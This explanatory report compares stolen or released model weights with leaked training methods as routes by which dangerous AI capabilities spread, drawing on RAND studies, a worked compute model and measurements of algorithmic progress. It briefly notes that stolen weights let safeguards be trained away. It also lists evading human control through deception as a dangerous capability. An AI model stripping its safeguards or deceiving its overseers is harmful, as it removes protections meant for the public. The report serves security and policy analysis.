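# Leaked training methods and stolen model weights as routes by which dangerous AI capabilities spread

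## Model weights, training methods and the ways each can spread

In AI safety and security, proliferation is the spread of AI capabilities from the developers who first produced them to other companies, governments, groups and individuals. Most of this spread is ordinary commerce and science, but it becomes a security concern when the capability is dangerous, such as serious help with a biological weapon. Someone who wants such a capability can obtain a finished model that has it or learn how to build one. RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a framework for protecting model files, in 2024. It did not publish a companion on protecting the methods used to produce those files until July 2026.

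### How a model is made

Three inputs go into a modern AI model. Compute is the chips, software and data centres that do the calculating. Data is the text, images and other examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures it uses to learn from them.

The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The final weights are saved in a file, and RAND's 2024 report describes them as the parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model and train it further.

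The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean data, then pretrain the model on enormous amounts of general material. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training then refines the base model with curated examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs much less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Finally, developers connect the model to an interface, content filters and "scaffolding", the extra software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer.

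Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of that investment. A thief would want them because copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison.

### What counts as a method

The RAND companion report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system by making it more capable, more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition includes both ideas and working implementations, but excludes compute, raw data and finished models. It also excludes textbook knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard way of working out how each weight should change), unless a company has built it into something proprietary.

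Training insights differ in the stage at which a developer uses them. Pretraining insights improve the model before or during its main training. For example, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network on less text or a smaller network on more. Researchers reported in 2022 that developers had often made their networks too large, and that smaller networks trained on more text performed better for the same compute.

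Post-training methods improve an existing base model, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This method did much to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

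Inference and deployment insights apply when the model is in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them. Checking takes less time than writing, so the user gets the answer sooner and the developer pays less to produce it.

The categories overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, under both post-training and inference. A larger problem for studying proliferation is that their definition is meant for keeping secrets, so it has little to do with knowledge that is already public. A published method can still give a capability to someone who lacked it, so "method" here covers both published and secret techniques.

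### The routes

Weights can leave a developer by release or by theft. In a release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies have embraced this practice, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credit it with narrowing China's gap with the United States. In a theft, an intruder or a disloyal employee takes weights that the developer meant to keep. Stolen weights tend to be more valuable because closed models are on average more capable than open-weight models.

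Training methods can spread in more ways than model weights can. Researchers publish them in papers, technical reports and code, where any competent team can learn them. Staff take them to new employers, including know-how that nobody wrote down. They also leak through stolen design documents, indiscreet conference talks and conversations with outsiders who know what to ask.

Distillation is a separate route, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer gains some of the stronger model's ability without seeing its weights or training recipe. Three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

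A stolen or published weight file can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so losing the weights can mean losing a few methods too. But a complete description of a training method contains no weights, so anyone who obtains it still has to do the training.

### Why some methods leak and others last

In the RAND scheme, four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect, and two more affect how valuable it is to whoever gets it.

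How easily a training method spreads depends most obviously on its size. A new prompt format or tuning trick fits into a few sentences, but a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize.

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people have access. A small research team can keep a secret, but many techniques are useless until the engineers who run the training jobs and maintain the servers know them too. Each of those engineers is another person an outsider can bribe, trick or hire.

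An insight's medium is the form in which it exists, and an insight often has more than one. The same training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and the memories of the people who devised it. A thief can steal the code or the document, or get the recipe by talking to one of those people, and a defence against one of these routes does not protect against the others.

Observability is the degree to which outsiders can infer the method from the product. A model's speed, outputs and test scores reveal something about its architecture. The general idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, was easy to notice and imitate. A subtle trick in the training process may leave no outward sign. Once the product is on sale, securing documents therefore does little to protect an observable insight, though it may still protect the details of how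 to apply it well.

The value of an insight depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. A highly transferable insight works across different models, chips and tasks, so it is useful to almost any developer, while a trick that suits one company's unusual hardware interests few people. Shelf life is how long an insight stays valuable. An insight can lose its value when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. Because this range is so wide, developers need to estimate the shelf life of each insight separately.

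The RAND team found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how large it is, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the easiest to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, which is compact enough to spread through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Google researchers published the transformer openly in 2017, so the example illustrates how small a transformative idea can be but is not evidence that such ideas leak in this way.

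Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, made the same point in March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and suspected that people were trying to steal them, perhaps successfully. He gave no example and was asking the US government to help protect companies like his own, but he is in a position to know what such secrets look like.

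Unlike training methods, weights are large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Moving that much data out of a data centre takes time and bandwidth, and a defender can watch for it. The developer also decides where the weights are stored. Even at the second of its five security levels, RAND's 2024 framework calls for weights to stay on servers and never on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. Developers usually have more than one copy, because they need the weights for training, research, internal use and serving customers, but they can count the copies and protect each one.

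No such rule is available for ideas, because researchers keep code on their own machines, discuss results in chat channels and documents, and remember what they learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

Training methods differ most from model weights in how they spread when the method is a simple idea. A large proprietary training pipeline is more like a weight file, because it is bulky, sits in repositories, and cannot be rebuilt from a spoken description. A short conversation can reveal that something works and roughly how. That can save a rival months of failed experiments, or very little, depending on how much of the difficulty lay in having the idea rather than in the engineering.

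### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm. In 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, named three: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. These are still the usual categories, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has sections on all of them. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

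Amodei described Anthropic's threshold in this area as the point at which an unskilled person, simply by talking to the model and following its instructions, could do what now takes something like a PhD in virology. He reckoned that passing it without safeguards would raise the number of people able to do such highly destructive things from tens of thousands to tens of millions. The numbers are a rough illustration of why the concern is about spread, since a much smaller group of people already has the same ability.

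Under NTIA's definition, a model counts as dangerous even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching its harmful abilities. This matters for weights because the safeguards limit what the public service will do but leave those abilities in the weights, and someone who has the file can train the refusals away.

It is harder to say which methods are dangerous. Some insights help in only one field and are fairly easy to assess. For example, a technique that improves medical reasoning is less worrying than one that lowers the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. But most insights raise general ability, as do nearly all the examples in the RAND catalogue, which include better optimisers, more efficient memory use and improved ways to learn from feedback. A method like this makes a model better at chemistry homework and very probably at chemical weapons too. Brass-Gershovich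 and colleagues consider it an open and highly contested question whether society gains or loses when general methods spread.

Their catalogue does contain one technique aimed at particular fields, supervised fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset. The technique is general and widely known. The dataset makes the result hazardous, but their definition of an insight excludes raw data. A rule that guarded only hazard-specific methods might therefore cover few methods.

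### Where the danger sits

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) states that once powerful weights or critical insights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard. It lists separate measures for weights and for insights but does not settle which deserve more effort.

There is a good argument for putting weights first, since only a trained model can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure, and a stolen recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. The argument for methods is that a weight file is one model, which will become outdated, while a method improves every model its owner trains afterwards. In the RAND team's terms, weights let an adversary use a particular frontier system, and insights give the capacity to build such systems. Post-training and inference methods complicate the comparison,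 since many are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a base model that anyone can download. In that case the two routes combine, because the weights are already public and a leaked method supplies the missing know-how.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, another RAND study, Sytsma (2026) doubts that control over models can be permanent and argues that controlling whatever turns models into harms matters more in the long run. Even if so, delay has value, and a developer or government still has to decide what to guard in the meantime.

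A developer that secures its servers and doesn't publish its most capable weights can prevent most of the spread of a dangerous capability if the danger lies only in the finished model. But if the research behind the model is enough to reproduce the capability, a rival could do so using papers, leaked documents and the knowledge of former staff, even if every weight file stays safe.

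## Theory: what a thief gains from weights and from methods

How far a rival could get with stolen research depends on the chips, data and engineers it already has. A thief needs much less to use stolen weights. The best-known arguments for guarding weights are about a small group that wants to do harm, while those for guarding research are about a government that wants to lead in AI.

### The case for weights

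Sella Nevo led RAND's work on protecting model weights and later co-wrote its companion report on insights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the interviewer asked him why he had started with weights, since she would have guessed that the code or the most powerful algorithms mattered more. Nevo agreed that code, algorithms and training data all deserve protection, but argued that the weights are the product of everything a developer has already paid for.

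Nevo cited estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took $78 million and thousands of processor-years, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4 is also rumoured to have used more than ten terabytes of training data. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs, as well as the research into methods and the spending on staff and infrastructure that the estimates leave out. Running the model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

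The interviewer objected that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo replied that this matters if the thief is a country competing for economic progress, although even then the theft might put it years ahead of where it would have been. His main worry was someone using a model to do something terrible, and a model that can help with that today can still help after its developer releases a better one. This seems right for biological weapons but less clearly right for hacking, where defenders can use the newer model to find and fix the flaws that the stolen one would exploit.

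Nevo's point about running costs is weaker now, because newer models often reason at length before answering. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stalls at about the GPT-4 level and developers get better results by using a hundred times more compute on each answer. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he took to be falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model on the scale of a leading company would spend far more on running it than the training had cost.

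Training did not stall in this way, but the point about running costs still holds for a thief with many users. It matters less for a group that wants help with one weapon, which needs far fewer answers than a company with millions of customers. Ord also observes that a user can save the extra compute for the few problems that need it.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle to using stolen weights than it seems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that households cannot run frontier models efficiently at large scale on ordinary consumer equipment. But Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, describes people running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs for fun. Both can be true, since a single user who is willing to wait for slow output doesn't need efficiency or scale.

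### The case for methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training methods would help China little. Weights would matter later, once models were far more powerful, but the companies were already developing the methods for building those models. He concluded that the methods needed strong protection years before the weights did.

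Aschenbrenner estimated that the leading American developers' secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude), and that American developers would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth ten times the compute and a four-year lead a hundred times. A six-month lead is worth less than twice the compute, so his estimate depends heavily on how far behind Chinese developers are. He also guessed that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold, an effect that would be canceled if leaks erased a one-year American lead in methods.

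His other argument was that some methods allow progress that extra compute cannot. Developers were running out of good text to train on, and he expected scaling up existing models to stop working soon. A company that got past this limit, perhaps through reinforcement learning or model-written training data, would have a method that a rival could not replace with more chips. The argument holds only if the rival cannot find the same method itself. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in April 2025, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model competitive with OpenAI's o1 one month after o1 came out, though it puts the true gap at more than a month.

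A stolen method also keeps its value from one model to the next, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who stole that technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful. Once the technique's developers published it, a stolen copy gave no advantage over anyone who could read the paper.

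Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the compute, data and engineers to carry out a whole training recipe can still sell the insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap in capability.

Compute may be the hardest of the three to get. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also described compute as the most important ingredient in frontier models. The tighter export controls it wants would also hold back its Chinese competitors. But its position is consistent with its chief executive's worry about stolen secrets, since better methods let their owner do more with the same compute.

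### What a weight file reveals

How much of the method a thief can recover from stolen weights depends partly on how the developer saved them. According to one answer to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a weight file lists the sizes and often the names of the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its layers. Sometimes the file also describes the architecture directly. Nevo was more cautious, saying that a thief can't always infer the exact architecture from the weights, though he considered this a minor obstacle.

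A stolen weights file doesn't record how the developer chose the training data, in what order it used them, or which experiments failed. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the methods.

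### A worked example

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, lets us compare stealing weights with stealing methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses methods that are one year old, its methods are about a third as efficient as the leader's, and its effective compute is about 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 of the leader's.

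If the follower's compute and methods both improve at these rates, its effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year takes ln(*F*) ÷ ln(*g*) years to grow by a factor *F*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The times to reach the leader's present level are then:

- Unaided: ln(30) ÷ ln(15) = 3.40 ÷ 2.71 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months.
- With the leader's methods: ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.
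- With the leader's weights: none.

If the follower cannot get more compute, perhaps because of export controls, only its methods improve and the yearly factor falls from 15 to 3. The follower then needs ln(30) ÷ ln(3) = 3.1 years unaided, or ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.1 years with the leader's methods.

| Follower's compute | Unaided | With the leader's methods | With the leader's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
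| Grows fivefold a year | 15 months | 10 months | None |
| Frozen | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | None |

Stealing methods that are a year ahead saves a follower about five months if its compute is growing and a full year if its compute is fixed. A follower with growing compute would have closed part of the gap with extra chips anyway. The time saved is the length of the lead multiplied by the share of progress that comes from methods. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, that share is ln(3) ÷ ln(15), or about 41%. If methods improved ninefold a year instead, the saving would rise to about seven months. Estimates of the rate vary, and the threefold figure comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023.

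A follower that steals the weights still needs 15 months to train its own matching model, or 3.1 years if its compute doesn't grow. The stolen weights therefore stay valuable longest for followers least able to train a comparable model. After 15 months, the leader has about thirty times its present effective compute.

The example treats capability as depending only on effective compute, which leaves out data and any breakthrough of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind. It also assumes that the follower's engineers can apply the leader's methods at once and that training takes no time. A real training run takes weeks or months, and the buyer of a recipe has to wait for it, while the thief of a weight file does not.

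### Methods the follower would have found anyway

The ten-month figure also assumes that after the theft the follower keeps improving its methods as fast as the leader does. A follower might instead invent little and pick up the leader's methods a year late, from papers, new staff and its own rediscoveries. Stealing today's methods would give it at once what it would have learned over the next year. It would then have nothing new to learn until the methods the leader develops after the theft begin to reach it.

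The stolen methods give this follower an advantage in effective compute that starts at threefold and shrinks to nothing over twelve months. The follower has better models during that time. But it would have needed 15 months to reach the leader's present level without the theft, and it still gets there on the same date. The same is true with frozen compute.

A follower with more chips gains more from the theft. With a third of the leader's compute, it would reach the leader's present level in about 9.7 months unaided and 8.2 months with the stolen methods. With as much compute as the leader, it would take nearly five months unaided, and the theft would remove that wait entirely. So a single theft of methods that were about to spread anyway mainly helps followers that already have almost enough compute. To save the full five months in the original example, the follower needs either research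 as good as the leader's or a continuing leak, such as a spy who reports every month.

### Weights that can do research

Weights are more valuable to a thief if the stolen model can help build the next one. Aschenbrenner expected models to become capable of this. He worried most that a rival would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as AI research was about to speed up dramatically. He thought China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and erase any American lead.

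*AI 2027* places this change in early 2026, when its fictional American developer, OpenBrain, is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with its own model's help. The worst security failure, previously a leak of secrets, becomes a theft of the model's weights, which would speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

In the worked example, if the follower's compute is frozen and its methods improve one and a half times as fast, it trains a model at the leader's present level in about 2.1 years instead of 3.1. That is almost as soon as if it had stolen the leader's methods. With growing compute it needs about 12.5 months, which saves less time than stealing the methods would. In both cases it can use the stolen model while it waits.

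There is now evidence of such an effect inside a real company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up.

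A thief would probably gain less than this, because it would have less compute for experiments and already has AI assistants of its own, so the stolen model would help only to the extent that it is better than those. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently considers knowledge about its research worth protecting too.

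### How cheaper training spreads capabilities

Even without theft, capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of this process. A developer's money buys computing operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time.

The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance each year, for both large and small developers.

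Pilz and colleagues imagine a new capability that a model gains when its performance passes a threshold. The company with the largest budget reaches the threshold first. As training gets cheaper, a company with a moderate budget follows, and eventually an individual can afford to reach it too. By then the capability has spread, but the first company is far beyond the threshold and has kept its lead.

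The growth rates give a rough idea of how long this takes. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that makes training a given model about 4.2 times cheaper each year, close to Ord's fourfold. Someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget and year-old methods would reach the leader's present level in ln(3,000) ÷ ln(4.2), or about five and a half years. Having the leader's methods would save about nine months of that, and having the weights would save all of it.

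This simple model assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods and uses only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. As companies grew more secretive, new methods began to spread mainly through leaks, staff moves and independent discovery. A leaked method helps only those who lacked it, so it brings the threshold closer and also narrows the leader's advantage, which would stay intact if the method reached everyone at once. Released or stolen weights let the recipient use a model without paying to train it.

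The leader's advantage protects the public from some dangers more than others. A developer with a better model can look for software flaws before someone with a weaker model exploits them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn, even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. When a malicious group crosses the threshold for causing harm therefore matters more in biology than how far it trails the leader.

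Small specialised models are an important exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. A small group could afford to train a tool of that size, so a leaked method and the right data might be nearly as useful as the weights.

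Muffett concludes from the spread of open models that guarding weights is pointless, and compares it with AT&T's attempt to restrict the source code of the Unix operating system. Universities largely ignored the restrictions, and free Linux software eventually made them irrelevant. But by his account that took about twenty years, from around 1975 to 1995. Such a delay may not matter for a commercial product, but even a few years would be valuable if the product could help someone make a pathogen.

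### Who gains what

Stolen weights may be used by someone other than the thief. Banerjee points out that a state could sell them to another state, and that activists could post them online for ideological reasons, which would make them available to everyone at once. He thinks thieves would struggle to make money by selling public access, because the original developer can run the model more cheaply. The developer could also recognise its own model, for instance by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase.

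Thieves also differ in resources. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the attackers that RAND's security levels are meant to stop. A hobbyist has up to $1,000 and a few days. A criminal syndicate has up to $1 million and about ten experienced people, and a leading state's top-priority operation has up to $1 billion and about a thousand. These budgets are for the theft, but they also suggest who could use a training recipe afterwards.

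| Recipient | Gain from weights | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The largest gain relative to their own means: a model they could not train for years, without safeguards, which they can run slowly at home or faster on rented chips | Little from methods for training large models; more from cheap techniques for improving a public model, or from a recipe for a small specialised one |
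| Criminal group | Help with hacking or fraud that no company monitors; possible resale to a state, though Banerjee doubts the price would be high | Mainly something to sell to a better-equipped buyer, or a way to close one specific gap |
| Rival company | A view of the architecture, a source of training data for its own models and perhaps faster research; selling the model openly risks exposure | Better versions of every model it trains, until others find the same methods; worth most if it already has nearly enough chips |
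| State | Immediate use in hacking, surveillance or weapons work, and faster AI research if the model is good enough | A lasting gain if it has the chips and engineers and the leak continues; a smaller and slower one if it lacks compute |

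## Measurements: how much of AI progress comes from methods

The worked example above assumed that better methods make training three times as efficient each year. If the true rate is much lower, a rival can make up for missing secrets with a few more chips, but if it is higher, the rival needs much more hardware to make up for even a short lead in methods.

Researchers measure the rate of progress in methods by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source models and found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. They also observed that these gains multiply with those from hardware.

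### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The threefold rate matches an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered results for 231 language models on two standard bodies of text, one from Wikipedia and the other the Penn Treebank. Researchers score models on such text by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, and lower is better for both.

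The models in the collection differed in performance as well as size, so Ho and colleagues could not simply line up matching pairs. They fitted an equation to all of them instead:

loss = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. They then added time to the equation, treating a model from a later year as if it had more weights and more training text than it did. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the yearly gains in "effective" weights and text together give the yearly saving in compute.

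On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Between 2014 and 2023, methods would have improved efficiency about 22,000-fold, while developers increased their compute about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods accounted for about 42% of the combined growth, almost the same share as in the worked example. In a separate calculation, methods accounted for a smaller share, between 5% and 40%, of the reduction in the models' perplexity.

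Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because they did not directly observe a gain of that size in their data. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the total about tenfold. Even then, methods would have improved about twofold a year.

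### Newer estimates

The 2024 estimate covered only pretraining. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price users paid for a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value.

Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers compete. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. They then subtracted a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, and 3.2-fold on the science test (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

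The agreement with the older estimate is encouraging but a little tentative. The threefold gain appears only among models that beat earlier ones on price or score. Across all the open-weight models, the price of a given science score did not clearly fall. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it or by distilling it from a larger one (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). Some of the threefold gain may therefore have come from extra training compute rather than new ideas.

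Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher number. Any one benchmark is useful only for a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 38 of them, with results for 179 models, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation contains models of several sizes that Meta built with the same recipe, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average value of *k* was 0.168.

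Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)) to get the same improvement. But the estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The first two LLaMA generations imply a four- or fivefold gain each year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to discard. Their full range is from 1 (no progress in methods) to 50.

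The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year over the same data, so methods would account for just over half of the gain. This share is higher than in the 2024 estimate, perhaps partly because benchmarks capture gains from post-training that loss on Wikipedia text does not. Ho and colleagues also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled from about April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models.

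Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise reports a speed-up around that time on three of four measures. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. So the new methods helped a lot on some tasks and apparently little on others. Within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and also gave models more compute for each answer, so some of the improvement came from compute at the time of use.

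### Which methods account for the gain

An ablation study removes one technique at a time from a modern system and measures how much worse the system performs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced its activation functions, optimiser and other components with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

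Most of the techniques mattered little, and nearly all made training less than twice as efficient. Together with the switch to the transformer, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement. Evidently the effects of some techniques overlap, so adding a second one helps less than it would alone.

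This is very far from 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suspected that scale explained the difference. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The 2022 discovery that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained on contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they counted contributes a factor of about 2.6.

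The total gain is about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the 2022 correction account for 88% of it. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, and a small error in the trend would change it a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the trend by a quarter in either direction, the transformer and the correction still accounted for most of the gain.

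If this is right, the same method is worth much more to a company with a large cluster than to a small group. A developer with a budget of just 10^16 operations would have gained only about twentyfold from a decade of better methods, less than from better chips. Such methods are also hard to find without a lot of compute, because they look unimpressive in small tests. A well-equipped rival could therefore learn from a leak which ideas are worth a large, expensive trial, while a poorly equipped one would have little use for the same information.

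Neither ablations nor Ho and colleagues' equation can reveal much about the contribution of training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested it directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public body of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. With 10^19 operations of compute, newer text saved a factor of 12.0 in compute and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a developer could benefit from either without the other.

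The newer text collections are larger, and their makers filter them much more carefully, for instance by training a separate program to predict which pages will help. Skill at filtering counts as a method here, though the text does not. On this evidence, a thief who took only the network design would miss most of the gain. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering probably matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

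They also think efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on model recipes. As networks and clusters grow, training runs become unstable or run out of memory, and many innovations exist to prevent this. Such a method may save no operations, so it barely registers in any of these estimates, but without it a developer could not use its chips to train a single large model.

### The companies' own records

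The companies that invent recent methods hold the best evidence on them, and in late 2026 two of these companies published some of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety limits, and he acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

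*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase in compute removes less of the remaining loss.

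METR's chart plots loss against the date of each model, not its training compute, so it cannot show whether the break came from bigger runs or from better methods, perhaps ones that AI systems helped to find. *gw's Shortform*, a forum post (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research reached its models at once, along with a large increase in compute. The post cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a base model from about March 2026, known as Spud, brought together two years of research. gw does not claim to be sure of this explanation.

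The two explanations have more similar implications for leaks than they seem to. If the second is right, anyone who copied OpenAI's research notes in late 2025 would have obtained up to two years of findings not yet used in any released model, though rivals may have made some of the same discoveries themselves.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind its models.

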